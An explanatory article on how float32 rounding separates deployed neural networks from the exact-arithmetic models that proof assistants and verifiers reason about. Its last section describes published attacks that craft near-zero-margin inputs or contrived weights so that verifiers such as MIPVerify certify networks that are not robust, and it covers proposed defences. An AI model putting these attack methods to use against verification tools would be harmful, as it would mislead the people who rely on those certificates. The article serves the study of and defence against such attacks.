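# Float32 neural networks and their exact-arithmetic models in proof assistants

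## What a float32 network computes and what a proof assistant checks

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns another list, such as one score for each kind of object the image might show. Training sets the constants, which then stay fixed while the network computes its outputs with ordinary arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. Computers do this arithmetic with a limited number of digits. PyTorch and TensorFlow, two of the main libraries for building networks, use a 32-bit number format by default (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*).

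A proof assistant is a program that mechanically checks every step of a proof. To prove something about a network in a proof assistant, one must first define the network mathematically, and it is convenient to use exact numbers, either fractions or reals. The function in the proof then has the same weights and formula as the program that runs, but it uses exact arithmetic instead of float32.

### Layers, neurons and ReLU

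A feedforward network sends its input through a sequence of layers, each of which feeds only the next. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, write layer i as

x_i = σ(W_i x_{i−1} + B_i)

Here x_{i−1} is the list of numbers that the previous layer produced, W_i is a table of weights, B_i is a list of constants called biases, and σ is an activation function applied to each entry separately. Each row of W_i holds the weights of one neuron. The neuron multiplies each incoming number by the matching weight and sums the products (this sum is a dot product), then adds its bias and applies σ. A common choice for σ is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined by ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

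For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −3 and bias 1 turns the inputs 4 and 2 into 8 − 6 + 1 = 3, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The inputs 1 and 2 give 2 − 6 + 1 = −3, which ReLU turns into 0.

Neurons in real networks have many more inputs. A neuron that takes a small 28 by 28 pixel image as input adds up 784 products, and the formula does not specify the order of the additions. In exact arithmetic, every order gives the same sum.

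### Robustness and verifiers

A classifier is a network whose last layer gives one score per class, and it labels each input with the highest-scoring class. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can sometimes change the label. Much of the work on verifying networks aims to rule this out by proving robustness, which means that the classifier gives the same label to every input within a stated distance of a given one.

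Ren and colleagues state it as an inequality. Let x_0 be the given input, i_0 its label and ε a small positive number. The network N is robust at x_0 if, for every x that differs from x_0 by at most ε in each entry, and for every other class i,

N(x)_{i_0} − N(x)_i > 0.

The score of the original class must stay strictly higher than all the others. Testing can refute this claim with one counterexample, but it can hardly prove it, because the region contains far too many inputs to test.

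A verifier is a program that tries to prove such a property for every input in the region. It returns one of three answers, which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) encodes as 1 for "proved", −1 for "counterexample found" and 0 for "inconclusive". To prove the property, the verifier computes a lower bound on the gap between the scores that holds across the whole region. The property holds if this bound is positive, but it may also hold if the bound is negative, because the bound can be lower than the smallest actual gap.

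Many current verifiers then split the problem, a strategy called branch and bound. They pick one ReLU and treat separately the cases where its input is negative and where it is not. In each case that ReLU is a straight line, so the bounds become tighter. The verifier keeps splitting until every branch has a positive bound, it finds a counterexample, or it runs out of time. The number of cases can double with each ReLU, and for the most popular kinds of network and property the exact problem is NP-complete, so in practice the worst cases take a very long time. Verifiers have still improved a lot, and Manino and colleagues cite robustness proofs for networks with more than a million neurons. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition covered here of the tools' annual competition, in which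 the organizers run every entry themselves on standard hardware and compare speed and scale.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if the property is true whenever the verifier returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property is true. A verifier that gives an inconclusive answer for a true property is therefore incomplete, but it can still be sound.

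### The float32 format

Float32 is the 32-bit format that IEEE 754, the international standard for floating-point arithmetic, calls binary32. It works like scientific notation in base two, with a fixed number of significant digits and a movable point. One bit s holds the sign, eight bits hold an exponent e between 0 and 255, and 23 bits b_1 to b_23 hold a fraction. For most bit patterns the value is

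(−1)^s · 2^(e−127) · 1.b_1b_2…b_23

In *The IEEE 754 Standard*, Zimmermann gives the example of s = 0, e = 124 and b_2 as the only nonzero fraction bit, which represents 2^−3 · (1 + 2^−2) = 0.15625. The significand consists of a leading 1 followed by the digits b_1 to b_23. Normal numbers always have this leading 1, so the format does not store it, and 23 stored bits give 24 bits of precision.

Float32 has a fixed number of significant digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. The gap is 2^−23 between 1 and 2, and it doubles at every power of two. Between 2^23 and 2^24 it is exactly 1, so float32 contains every whole number in that range. The gap becomes 2 at 2^24 (16,777,216), so float32 contains no odd numbers above that point.

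The lowest and highest exponent values have special meanings:

| Exponent e | Fraction bits | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | all zero | +0 or −0 |
| 0 | not all zero | subnormal number, (−1)^s · 2^−126 · 0.b_1b_2…b_23 |
| 1 to 254 | any | normal number, by the formula above |
| 255 | all zero | +∞ or −∞ |
| 255 | not all zero | NaN, "not a number" |

Subnormal numbers fill the gap between zero and the smallest positive normal number, 2^−126. They go down to 2^−149 and have fewer significant bits as they get smaller. Because of them, subtracting two different float32 numbers never gives zero. The largest finite value is about 3.4 · 10^38, and a result well beyond it in either direction becomes +∞ or −∞. Operations with no sensible answer, such as 0/0 or ∞ − ∞, return NaN.

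NaN and the two zeros cause trouble in proofs out of proportion to how often they occur. Under the standard's comparison, NaN is not equal to itself, while +0 and −0 are equal. Yet dividing 1 by +0 gives +∞ and dividing 1 by −0 gives −∞, as Lean's *Floating-Point Numbers* illustrates. So two familiar laws, that x = x and that equal inputs give equal outputs, both fail for float equality.

The sum or product of two float32 numbers is usually not a float32 number, so the computer has to round it. For addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root, IEEE 754 requires the computer to return the exact result, rounded once (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023, *Floating-point arithmetic*). By default, the computer rounds to the nearest float32 number. If the exact result lies halfway between two neighbours, it chooses the "even" one, whose last significand bit is 0.

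Zimmermann gives two examples of ties-to-even rounding. The sum 1 + 2^−24 lies exactly halfway between 1 and the next float32 number, 1 + 2^−23, and rounds down to 1, the even neighbour. Adding 2^−24 to 1 + 2^−23 also gives a result halfway between two float32 numbers, but here the upper one is even, so the sum rounds up. Boldo and colleagues note that ties-to-even has no bias in either direction, which matters in long sums.

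Within the normal range, one rounding to nearest changes a number by at most the unit roundoff, a relative error of u = 2^−24, or roughly 0.00000006. A single float32 operation is therefore very accurate. For the five operations above, the inputs also completely determine the result, but for functions such as the exponential, the standard only recommends correct rounding.

### Proof assistants and kernel evaluation

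Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean and Isabelle/HOL are among the best-known proof assistants. A user defines some objects, states a theorem about them and builds the proof with commands called tactics, many of which search for parts of the proof automatically. Tactics can be large, complicated programs, and they can have bugs. To guard against this, Rocq and Lean require each tactic to produce a piece of a proof term, the proof written out in a small core language. A separate component, the kernel, checks the finished term. Because of this separation, which the Rocq manual calls the de Bruijn criterion, users need to trust only the small kernel. Lean's kernel is small enough that outsiders can write their own version and recheck proofs independently, according to *What is the kernel?*, a guide to its design.

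The kernel checks a proof against the definitions in the file. If a definition is meant to describe a program on another machine, the kernel cannot test whether the description is right.

Kernels also compute. Lean's *The Type System* lists the reduction rules: the kernel may replace a name by its definition, substitute an argument into the body of a function, or carry out one step of a recursion. Two expressions that reduce to the same thing count as equal by definition, and the kernel accepts either in place of the other. For example, the expression 2·3 + 4, taken from Rocq's documentation, reduces to 10. To prove that 2·3 + 4 = 10, a user can submit the trivial proof that a thing equals itself. The kernel reduces the left side to 10 and accepts the proof. This is kernel evaluation, in which the kernel computes a value by its own rules, without an outside calculator, so that the result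 is a theorem.

Yes-or-no questions work the same way. Lean's `decide` tactic takes a procedure for settling a statement and, according to Lean's documentation, has the kernel reduce it. If the result is "true", the statement is proved. In principle, this could settle whether a network's score on a particular input exceeds a threshold.

All of this works only if the kernel can unfold every definition involved. Reduction stops at an opaque function, which has a name and a type but no definition the kernel can compute with. Lean's floating-point sine function is an example.

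### One neuron, two answers

Consider a neuron with three inputs, all equal to 1, with weights 2^24, 1 and −2^24 and no bias. The products are the weights themselves, and float32 represents all three exactly. The exact sum is

2^24 + 1 − 2^24 = 1

and ReLU leaves it at 1.

When a float32 program adds the products from left to right, the exact result of the first addition is 2^24 + 1 = 16,777,217. Float32 cannot represent this number because its values are 2 apart just above 2^24. The number lies halfway between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, which are 8,388,608 and 8,388,609 times the spacing. Ties round to the even multiple, so the sum becomes 2^24. Subtracting 2^24 then leaves 0, which the neuron returns.

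If the program instead starts by adding the first and third products, it gets (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 = 1, with no rounding. The remaining grouping, 2^24 + (1 − 2^24), also gives 1, because float32 can represent 1 − 2^24 = −16,777,215 exactly.

Every operation worked correctly. The only rounding changed its result by one part in 16,777,217, which is within the unit roundoff, and the subtraction after it was exact. But the rounding had already removed the small part of the number that should have been the answer, so when the subtraction cancelled the large part, a relative error of less than one ten-millionth became an error of 100 percent in the output.

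Szász and colleagues use this same sum to show the effect of precision. The 64-bit format has 53 bits of precision, so it can represent 2^24 + 1 exactly, and the left-to-right sum is 1. But if 2^53 replaces 2^24, the 64-bit result is 0 in one order and 1 in another.

The difference can decide whether a property holds. Suppose the sum is the original class's score minus another class's score, and robustness requires the original class to score strictly higher. A gap of 1 meets this requirement, but a gap of 0 is a tie and does not.

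Weights of sixteen million next to a weight of 1 are contrived, but Manino and colleagues give an example with more ordinary numbers. The activation function SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), never decreases over the reals as x grows. At x = 15 it equals 15/16 = 0.9375, which float32 represents exactly. Three float32 steps higher, at x = 15 + 3 · 2^−20, adding 1 gives a number halfway between two neighbouring float32 values, and it rounds up. This makes the denominator slightly too large, so the float32 result falls to about 0.93749994 even though the input rose. A proof that SoftSign never decreases would be correct for the real function, but its conclusion would be false for the float32 code.

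A proof assistant will accept theorems about any of these functions. If a user defines the neuron above over the rational numbers, the kernel can reduce it to 1, whatever order the definition lists the terms in. With a definition of float32 addition that the kernel can unfold, the user can also prove that the left-to-right neuron returns 0 and that the reordered one returns 1. These theorems don't contradict each other because they are about three different functions, though in conversation people call all three "the network". Ren and colleagues, like most of the machine-learning literature, define a network as a function from real vectors to real vectors. Under that definition, a theorem about "the network" concerns the exact sum, 1, even though the program that adds from left to right returns 0.

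## The exact model: a trained network over the rationals or the reals

The exact model of a trained network keeps its formula and its constants but drops the rounding. Let val(w) be the number that a finite float32 value w stands for. Layer by layer, the exact model N computes

x_i = σ(val(W_i) x_{i−1} + val(B_i))

where val applies to every entry of the tables, and every addition, multiplication and maximum is exact. N accepts any fractions or real numbers as inputs, including many that no float32 program could receive. It is a single function, whatever the order of the additions.

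### Importing the weights

A proof assistant can import the weights exactly, because every finite float32 number is a dyadic rational, an integer times a power of two. It can be written as m · 2^k, with |m| < 2^24 and k between −149 and 104. For a normal float32 number, moving the point in the significand 23 places to the right gives m, and lowering the exponent by 23 gives k. For example, the float32 number nearest to 0.1 is 13,421,773 · 2^−27.

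Written out in full, that number is 0.100000001490116119384765625. Every dyadic rational has a finite decimal expansion, but software usually prints far fewer digits. Nine significant digits are enough to distinguish any float32 number from its neighbours, so a float32 program that reads a nine-digit decimal rounds it back to the original weight. A proof assistant takes the decimal as an exact number instead of rounding it, and that number usually differs slightly from the original weight.

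*Formalizing Neural Networks* (Brucker and Stell, 2026) describes an Isabelle/HOL library that imports networks from TensorFlow and turns each weight into a decimal fraction of type real. In November 2025, one of the library's proofs stopped working. It compared an automatically imported network with a supposedly identical one written out in the file. In the mailing-list thread *AFP entry Neural_Networks*, Brucker (2025) traced the failure to four bytes of the weight file, which the 2025 release of Isabelle read as 0.007082077209 and the development version read as 0.007082077. Makarius (2025), in the same thread, pointed to recent changes in how Poly/ML, the compiler underneath Isabelle, handles real numbers.

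The bytes stand for 15,208,645 · 2^−31, which is 0.0070820772089064121246337890625. Another participant in the exchange with Brucker noted that both decimals round to this float32 number, so a float32 program would treat them alike. As real numbers, all three differ, and Isabelle was right to reject the proof. Brucker regarded the failure as a regression test working as intended, and the fix was to update the file to the new values. The April 2026 version of the library has 7082077/10^9, which is about 2 · 10^−10 below the weight that TensorFlow uses. This fraction can't be the exact weight, because its denominator has factors of 5 that the numerator doesn't cancel, and the denominator of a float32 number in lowest terms is always a power of 2.

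The loss is less than half the gap between neighbouring float32 numbers of that size. An importer can easily avoid it by writing m and k instead of a decimal. The exact model and the program then start from the same constants, so any difference between their results comes from the arithmetic.

### How exact values grow

Take a neuron with two inputs, both equal to the float32 number nearest to 0.1, and with weights 0.1 (again the nearest float32 number) and 1.5. Write m for 13,421,773. The exact sum is

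m² · 2^−54 + 1.5 · m · 2^−27 = 2,882,303,807,151,145 · 2^−54.

The exact sum's integer coefficient has 52 bits, but float32 has room for only 24. A program that rounds each product and then the sum returns 10,737,419 · 2^−26. Rounding the exact sum once would give 10,737,418 · 2^−26, which is the closest float32 number to the exact answer. Rounding the exact model's final output therefore doesn't reproduce the program's result.

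The 52 bits come from a general rule. Suppose that the inputs to a layer are integers of at most b bits on a common scale, meaning that they all share one power of two as a factor. The weights have the form m · 2^k, and k varies from weight to weight. If the largest and smallest k in the layer differ by s, then on the scale of the smallest k every weight is an integer of at most 24 + s bits. A product therefore has at most b + 24 + s bits. Adding n such products adds at most log₂ n bits, rounded up, and ReLU adds none, since it returns either zero or its input. Layer i thus satisfies

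b_i ≤ b_{i−1} + 24 + s_i + ⌈log₂ n_i⌉.

A bias typically adds one bit, or more if its scale is very different from the sum's. In the example, 0.1 has k = −27 and 1.5 is 12,582,912 · 2^−23, so s = 4. With n = 2, the bound is 24 + 24 + 4 + 1 = 53 bits, one more than the sum needs. If the result goes into a second layer with the single weight 0.1, the exact output has 76 bits.

The 24 bits added per layer are hard to avoid. In a chain of single neurons whose weights all have odd 24-bit integers m, the product of these integers is also odd, so it has no trailing zeros to drop. After L layers, the product has between 23L and 24L bits, before counting the input.

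For a wider network, suppose each neuron has 784 inputs and the exponents in each layer span a range of 10. Each layer then adds at most 44 bits, so after 100 layers a single value could take 4,400 bits, or 550 bytes, compared with four bytes in float32. Computing with such values is slow, but their size grows only linearly with depth.

Division makes the numbers grow much faster. SoftSign turns a positive fraction p/q into p/(p + q), so every neuron ends up with its own denominator. Adding n such fractions exactly may require multiplying all n denominators together. The numbers can then become n times as long at each layer, whereas a ReLU layer adds only a fixed number of bits.

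### Rational numbers or real numbers

An exact model can use rational or real numbers, and the choice determines what a kernel can compute. A rational number is a pair of integers. A kernel can add, multiply and compare such pairs, so it can in principle evaluate any ReLU network.

But many networks use functions that can give irrational outputs for rational inputs. The exponential, tanh and sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), do so for every nonzero rational input. Softmax can too, because it turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. If only the label matters, one can leave out a softmax on the last layer, because it preserves the order of the scores. One can't do the same for a softmax in the middle of a network.

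The real numbers contain all these values, but a kernel generally cannot compute with them. Proof assistants define a real number through an infinite object, such as a sequence of ever closer fractions. One can test whether a real number is positive by checking closer and closer approximations until one settles it, but if the number is exactly zero, this never ends. Comparing two class scores has the same problem when they are equal.

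There are ways to get partial answers. A proof assistant can prove that a real number lies between two fractions, and for many purposes that is enough. Brucker and Stell's library includes a proof method that tries Isabelle's procedure for such bounds at precision settings of 15, 30, 60 and 120 in turn. Brucker and Stell also define computable substitutes for the exponential activation functions, in which the polynomial

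1 + x + x²/2! + … + x^n/n!

takes the place of e^x. With rational inputs the result is rational. It is also a different function, sometimes very different. At x = 4 the sigmoid is about 0.98, but the substitute with n = 2 gives 1/(1 + 5), or about 0.17. A larger n helps, though a theorem about the substitute still isn't a theorem about the sigmoid until somebody bounds the difference.

### From the exact model to the program

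Let D be the deployed network, which takes float32 inputs x̂ to float32 outputs. Suppose that a kernel has accepted a theorem about the exact model N on a region R. To conclude that the program has the property P, one needs four premises, for some error allowance ε:

1. For every x in R, the output N(x) has property P, and it keeps the property if each score changes by up to ε.
2. The constants in N are the values of the weights and biases that the program loads.
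3. Whenever the program receives an input x̂ that the claim is meant to cover, val(x̂) lies in R.
4. For each such x̂, the scores in D(x̂) are finite and differ from those in N(val(x̂)) by at most ε.

It follows that D(x̂) has property P.

The kernel checks the theorem about N. If that theorem shows only that the correct class scores strictly higher, with no margin, it gives the first premise only for ε = 0, and the program would then have to match the exact model perfectly. The kernel cannot open the weight file, but an ordinary program can compare the constants, since there are finitely many. The premise about inputs concerns preprocessing, such as dividing each pixel by 255 and rounding.

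The kernel never checks the last premise, the rounding premise, because the function D doesn't appear in the file and so the premise isn't stated there.

The inference fails for the neuron with weights 2^24, 1 and −2^24. Its exact output is 1, which is positive, but the left-to-right program returns 0. The rounding premise therefore holds only if ε is at least 1, but an output of 1 can stop being positive if it changes by 1, so no ε satisfies both premises.

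Stating the rounding premise inside a proof assistant requires defining float32 arithmetic there too. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) does this in Lean by letting one description of a network stand for a function over the reals or over float32.

### What published formalizations do about rounding

Brucker and Stell mention the rounding and test for it. Their compass network takes nine pixels and returns one of four directions. They run the Isabelle version on four inputs and check that each output is within 0.001 of TensorFlow's. They allow this tolerance because Isabelle uses "perfect mathematical reals" and TensorFlow uses 32-bit floats. Isabelle runs the check by compiling the definitions to ordinary code and accepting the result, rather than by evaluating them in its kernel. The test is good evidence that the import worked, but it supports the rounding premise on only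 four inputs.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) state the premise in full in an appendix to *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and proved lower bounds on their accuracy. Each proof consists of a computation C, which takes the weights and returns a number b, and a mathematical argument Q that, for any weights, b is a valid lower bound. One of their methods proves a bound of about 95 percent on average, for models that are right 99.92 percent of the time.

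The argument Q is about real numbers, but both C and the model run in floating point. Gross and colleagues explain that extending the result to the float model requires two constants. The first, ε, bounds the difference between C over the reals and C as computed. The second, ε′, bounds the difference between the accuracy of the real model and that of the float model. The float model's accuracy is then at least b − ε − ε′. They expect existing methods to supply such constants, but leave this for future work.

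The first constant measures the accumulated rounding error in one calculation, while the second, ε′, depends on how many inputs get a different answer because of rounding. There are 64^4 = 16,777,216 equally likely inputs, so if rounding changes the number the model picks on j of them, the accuracies differ by at most j/16,777,216. A bound on ε′ therefore has to account for near-ties, because many of them could make ε′ large even when the rounding error is small. The brute-force proof, which runs the model on every input, can avoid both constants if it runs the deployed program itself and counts the correct answers.

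Checkers for the output of verifiers use exact arithmetic for another reason. The verifier Marabou splits on ReLUs and can produce a proof when it finds no counterexample. Within one branch, every constraint is linear. The constraints are the equations A x = 0, where A is a matrix and x is the vector of variables, and a lower and an upper bound on each variable. To show that a branch contains no counterexample, Marabou supplies a vector of multipliers w. The checker uses w to form a linear combination of the equations' left-hand sides, then computes the largest value this combination can take within the bounds. If that value is negative, the combination can't equal zero, so the branch is empty. This check is based on the Farkas lemma, which also guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the constraints have no solution.

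*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of checking whether a network's output y can lie between 4 and 5. The output satisfies 2f₂ − f₁ − y = 0, where f₁ and f₂ are the outputs of two ReLUs. In the branch where f₂ = 0, any y in that range makes the left side at most 0 − 0 − 4 = −4, so the equation has no solution there.

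A proof checker that computes in floating point can get a slightly negative value where the exact value is zero, and so accept a false proof. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, therefore rewrote Marabou's C++ checker in Imandra, a programming language with its own theorem prover and arbitrary-precision arithmetic. The first version was about 150 times slower than the original on aircraft collision-avoidance networks. For the 2024 version, Desmartin and colleagues proved the relevant direction of the Farkas lemma in Imandra, but left a full correctness proof of the checker for later. On 90 queries about a robot navigation network, this version took about 106 seconds on average, against 0.05 seconds for the C++ checker. They attributed much of the slowdown to data structures chosen to make proofs easy.

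All this removes rounding from the checker but not from the network. Desmartin and colleagues define a network as a function from real vectors to real vectors, so a proof that passes the check is about the exact model. They omit the rounding premise.

According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), which defines a standard language for questions to verifiers, many existing verifiers silently treat networks as functions over the reals. The standard makes the user declare this assumption through "real-valued queries", which use a special number type, real, and explicitly allow the verifier to ignore the network's actual number format. Anyone who reads such a query can see that its answer is still about the exact model. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) likewise acknowledges remaining floating-point issues in its robustness checker, which was proved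 correct in Dafny, a language for writing programs together with their proofs.

### Why people use exact models anyway

Exact arithmetic obeys the usual laws of algebra, and most proof automation depends on them. Another of Brucker and Stell's examples classifies lines in images of 2 by 2 pixels, using 16 hidden neurons that each return 0 or 1 depending on whether their input is positive. Isabelle simplifies the whole network to a short formula in one quantity,

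y = 2(x₃ + 2x₂ + 4x₁ + 8x₀),

where the x's are the pixels, and the output depends only on which of eight thresholds y exceeds. Isabelle then proves robustness claims almost automatically. One of them says that if x₃ and x₂ are between 0.96 and 1 and the other two pixels are between 0 and 0.04, the class never changes. Simplifying in this way means regrouping sums and collecting terms, and with float32 addition those steps can change the result.

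Exact proofs are also easy to share. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes that verifiers export their multipliers as fractions, which a small exact checker can test. Nobody has to trust the verifier, so it may use floating point, shortcuts and guesswork to find the multipliers. The paper also proves that for a system with d variables, at most d + 1 multipliers need to be nonzero, which keeps the proofs short.

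The real numbers add limits, derivatives and the existing theorems about them. *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function* (Bryant, Woodcock and Foster, 2025) uses the reals to prove the universal approximation theorem in Isabelle/HOL. The usual form of the theorem is that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. A network with float32 outputs can't do this, because the spacing between float32 values limits how close its outputs can get.

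In many cases the rounding is too small to matter. In the robustness claim about lines, y stays between 5.76 and 6.96, and the nearest thresholds are 5 and 7, so y is always at least 0.04 from a threshold. Float32 numbers of this size are less than a millionth apart. The float32 program almost certainly gives the same class throughout the region, and a bound on the rounding error could prove this. Such a proof needs a comfortable margin, however, and someone attacking a verifier can look for networks and inputs that have almost none.

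## Attacks that use the rounding a verifier ignores

Most verifiers compute in floating point themselves, so rounding can invalidate a robustness proof in two places. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) identifies these as the verifier's computation and the network's execution. Rounding in the verifier can lead it to report as proved a property that is false even for the exact model. Rounding in the network can make a property that holds for the exact model fail for the deployed network, as happens with the neuron with weights 2^24, 1 and −2^24.

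Szász and colleagues say a verifier has theoretical soundness if whatever it declares proved is true of the exact model, and practical soundness if it is true of the deployed network in its environment, which includes the precision, library, hardware and order of operations.

Before 2020, people had noticed that some verifiers occasionally gave wrong answers on large benchmarks. Two groups then showed how to cause wrong answers on purpose. Both attacked the verifier MIPVerify, but they used different rounding errors.

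### Inputs with almost no margin

MIPVerify is meant to be a complete verifier. It turns a robustness question into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which asks for the smallest value of a linear quantity under linear constraints, where some variables must be whole numbers. A variable that can only be 0 or 1 records which of its two straight pieces a ReLU is on. For an image x_0 with label t, a commercial solver called Gurobi then looks for the smallest value of the gap

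g(x) = N(x)_t − max_{i≠t} N(x)_i

over all images x within ε of x_0. This minimum is the margin of the proof.

The verifier returns "proved" for any positive margin, whether it is 5 or 0.0000001. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for images whose margin is so small that rounding in the deployed network is enough to change the label.

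Such images exist for practically any network. Let m(x) be the smallest gap for class t within ε of x. Suppose the network is robust at some image a of class t, so m(a) > 0, and gives another image b a different label, so m(b) < 0. The scores of a ReLU network change continuously with the input, and therefore so does m. This means m takes every value between m(a) and m(b) on the straight line from a to b. For any E > 0, however small, some image x on that line has 0 < m(x) < E. The network is robust at x, so a perfect verifier would have to certify it as robust there.

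To find one, Jia and Rinard took a test image that MIPVerify had proved robust and darkened it by multiplying every pixel by the same factor. They searched for the factor at which the verifier's answer changed, narrowing it down to within 10^−7 where the solver was fast enough. They then used the verifier to find an image in the allowed region with almost the smallest gap. They made random changes of at most 2 · 10^−7 to small patches of that image, keeping the ones that lowered the gap in the deployed network, until the label flipped. Changes this small hardly affect the exact scores, but they alter how the sums round, which makes the computed scores vary unpredictably.

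They trained one small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and another on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. Both networks were convolutional, which means that some layers slide a small table of weights across the image and take a dot product at each position. PyTorch offers several algorithms for this, which round differently, so Jia and Rinard attacked five of them separately. With 32 images from each dataset, this made 320 cases, and the attack succeeded in 82:

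| Convolution algorithm | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch's default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd algorithm is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, and it accounts for 32 of the 82 successes.

The success rate depends a lot on how long the verifier takes, because many attempts failed when MIPVerify timed out before the search got close enough to a zero margin. The attack worked in all 35 cases where the deployed network's gap on the chosen image was below 8.3 · 10^−7, and in 18 of them the network mislabelled the image before any random changes. The random search once overcame a gap as large as 3.2 · 10^−4.

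The attack exploits rounding in the network, but the experiment doesn't completely isolate that rounding. Gurobi computes with 64-bit floats, and Jia and Rinard allowed 3 · 10^−6 for the verifier's numerical error when they started their search for the smallest gap. This allowance is larger than the margins they were looking for, so some of the 82 proofs may have been false of the exact model as well. The continuity argument still holds for a verifier that never rounds.

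Incomplete verifiers are harder to attack this way. CROWN, which computes bounds layer by layer, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones. When the true margin is close to zero, CROWN's bounds are usually too loose to give a conclusive answer.

Jia and Rinard had to choose the weights as well as the input to fool CROWN. They built a small network with one neuron at the edge of becoming active, and set the competing score to a constant 10^−7. CROWN certified the network as robust, but each of the five implementations mislabelled some input in the region. Loose bounds had protected the MNIST network by accident, but someone who designs the network can get around them.

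### A solver that loses the 1

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, exploited rounding inside the solver instead. Their networks compute a sum of the form

ω − ω + 1

where ω is at least 2^54. This is the three-input neuron's sum again, with ω large enough that 64-bit floats can lose the 1 too. The deployed network adds the 1 last and correctly gets 1. A MILP solver rearranges and combines constraints according to its own rules, which are often secret. If it adds the 1 to ω first, it gets 0.

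The simplest example network has one input x between 0 and 1, and two classes. The neuron with the large weights should return 1 when x is below about one half and 0 when x is above it, and its value decides the class. If the solver loses the 1, the neuron appears to return 0 for every x, so every input appears to belong to the same class.

Zombori and colleagues used MIPVerify to check whether all inputs within distance 1 of x = 0.75 get the same label. This region covers the whole input range, so the right answer is no. They tried 500 random settings of another weight, each with 17 values of ω from 2^54 to 2^70. They ran all 8,500 combinations with three solvers, Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK, and every run ended with a false proof.

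They also made the sum control the output of an MNIST classifier, so that a small, specific change to any image, within the distance the verifier was supposed to cover, would alter its label. Adversarial error is the share of test images that a network gets wrong or can be made to get wrong within that distance. MIPVerify reported an adversarial error of 4.38 percent for the altered classifier, the same as for the original, but the altered classifier's true error was 100 percent.

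Murray lists this attack under rounding in the network's execution, while Szász and colleagues describe it as exploiting the verification algorithm. The second description fits better, because the exact model and the deployed network both get 1 and only the solver gets 0. MIPVerify's result was therefore false of the exact model too, which is a failure of theoretical soundness.

As a defence, Zombori and colleagues proposed randomly changing every weight by a small relative amount, for example up to one part in 10^9. For ω = 2^54, this changes each large weight by up to about 18 million. The two large weights then no longer cancel, and their difference is almost always so much larger than 1 that losing the 1 to rounding can't change its sign.

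About half the time the difference is positive, and the neuron still works as a switch, but the verifier can now detect it. Otherwise the difference is negative, so the neuron always returns 0 and the unwanted behaviour is gone. Either way, one can approve the perturbed network instead of the original.

Changing the weights by one part in 10^9 left the classifier's accuracy at 98.11 percent. When the switch still worked after the change, MIPVerify found the problem for 98.3 percent of test images, compared with 75.85 percent when the weights changed by up to one part in 1,000. Zombori and colleagues offered this method only as a defence against their own attack and expected other numerical attacks to be possible.

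Szász and colleagues later ran newer verifiers on the altered MNIST classifier. MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which use optimization in some form, missed the problem. DeepPoly, DeepZ, GCP-CROWN and the 64-bit version of β-CROWN, which work mainly by propagating bounds, found it. Sound bound propagation rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so its interval for ω + 1 − ω contains the exact value 1, even when the terms are added in the bad order. The four verifiers that found the problem failed on other networks, which Szász and colleagues built to behave differently depending on the precision or summation order of the deployed program.

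### How often ordinary networks are affected

Both attacks involve deliberately chosen inputs or weights. For networks that nobody has tampered with, the evidence so far suggests that rounding rarely changes a verdict, though it sometimes does near the threshold.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) reports a test of Marabou on networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Marabou reported proofs of 113 properties, with a separate certificate for each of the proofs' more than 1.46 million branches. A checker rejected 77 of these certificates, from 16 properties. The solver cvc5, which is too slow for whole networks but numerically more reliable, then proved all 77 branches, each in under 20 seconds. Numerical errors had probably invalidated some of Marabou's certificates, but its conclusions were right. In a robot navigation test by Desmartin and colleagues, their exact-arithmetic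 checker accepted every proof from Marabou.

Someone who can choose the input can find errors in unmodified models, however. Some tools compute a certified radius R for an input, within which the label should never change. For a linear classifier with two classes, weights w and bias b, the radius is

R = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖,

the distance from x to the boundary between the classes. Rounding can make the computed radius slightly too large. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched the thin shell this leaves for inputs with a different label. They succeeded for more than half of the inputs on random linear classifiers, up to 23 percent on a linear MNIST classifier and up to 15 percent on an MNIST neural network.

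In these figures, an attack counts as successful if the distance, itself computed in floating point, is at most R. The rates were lower but still above zero when an upper bound on the true distance had to be at most R. Many of these errors affect only the last digits of the radius, so the guarantee is false by an amount that would seldom matter in practice.

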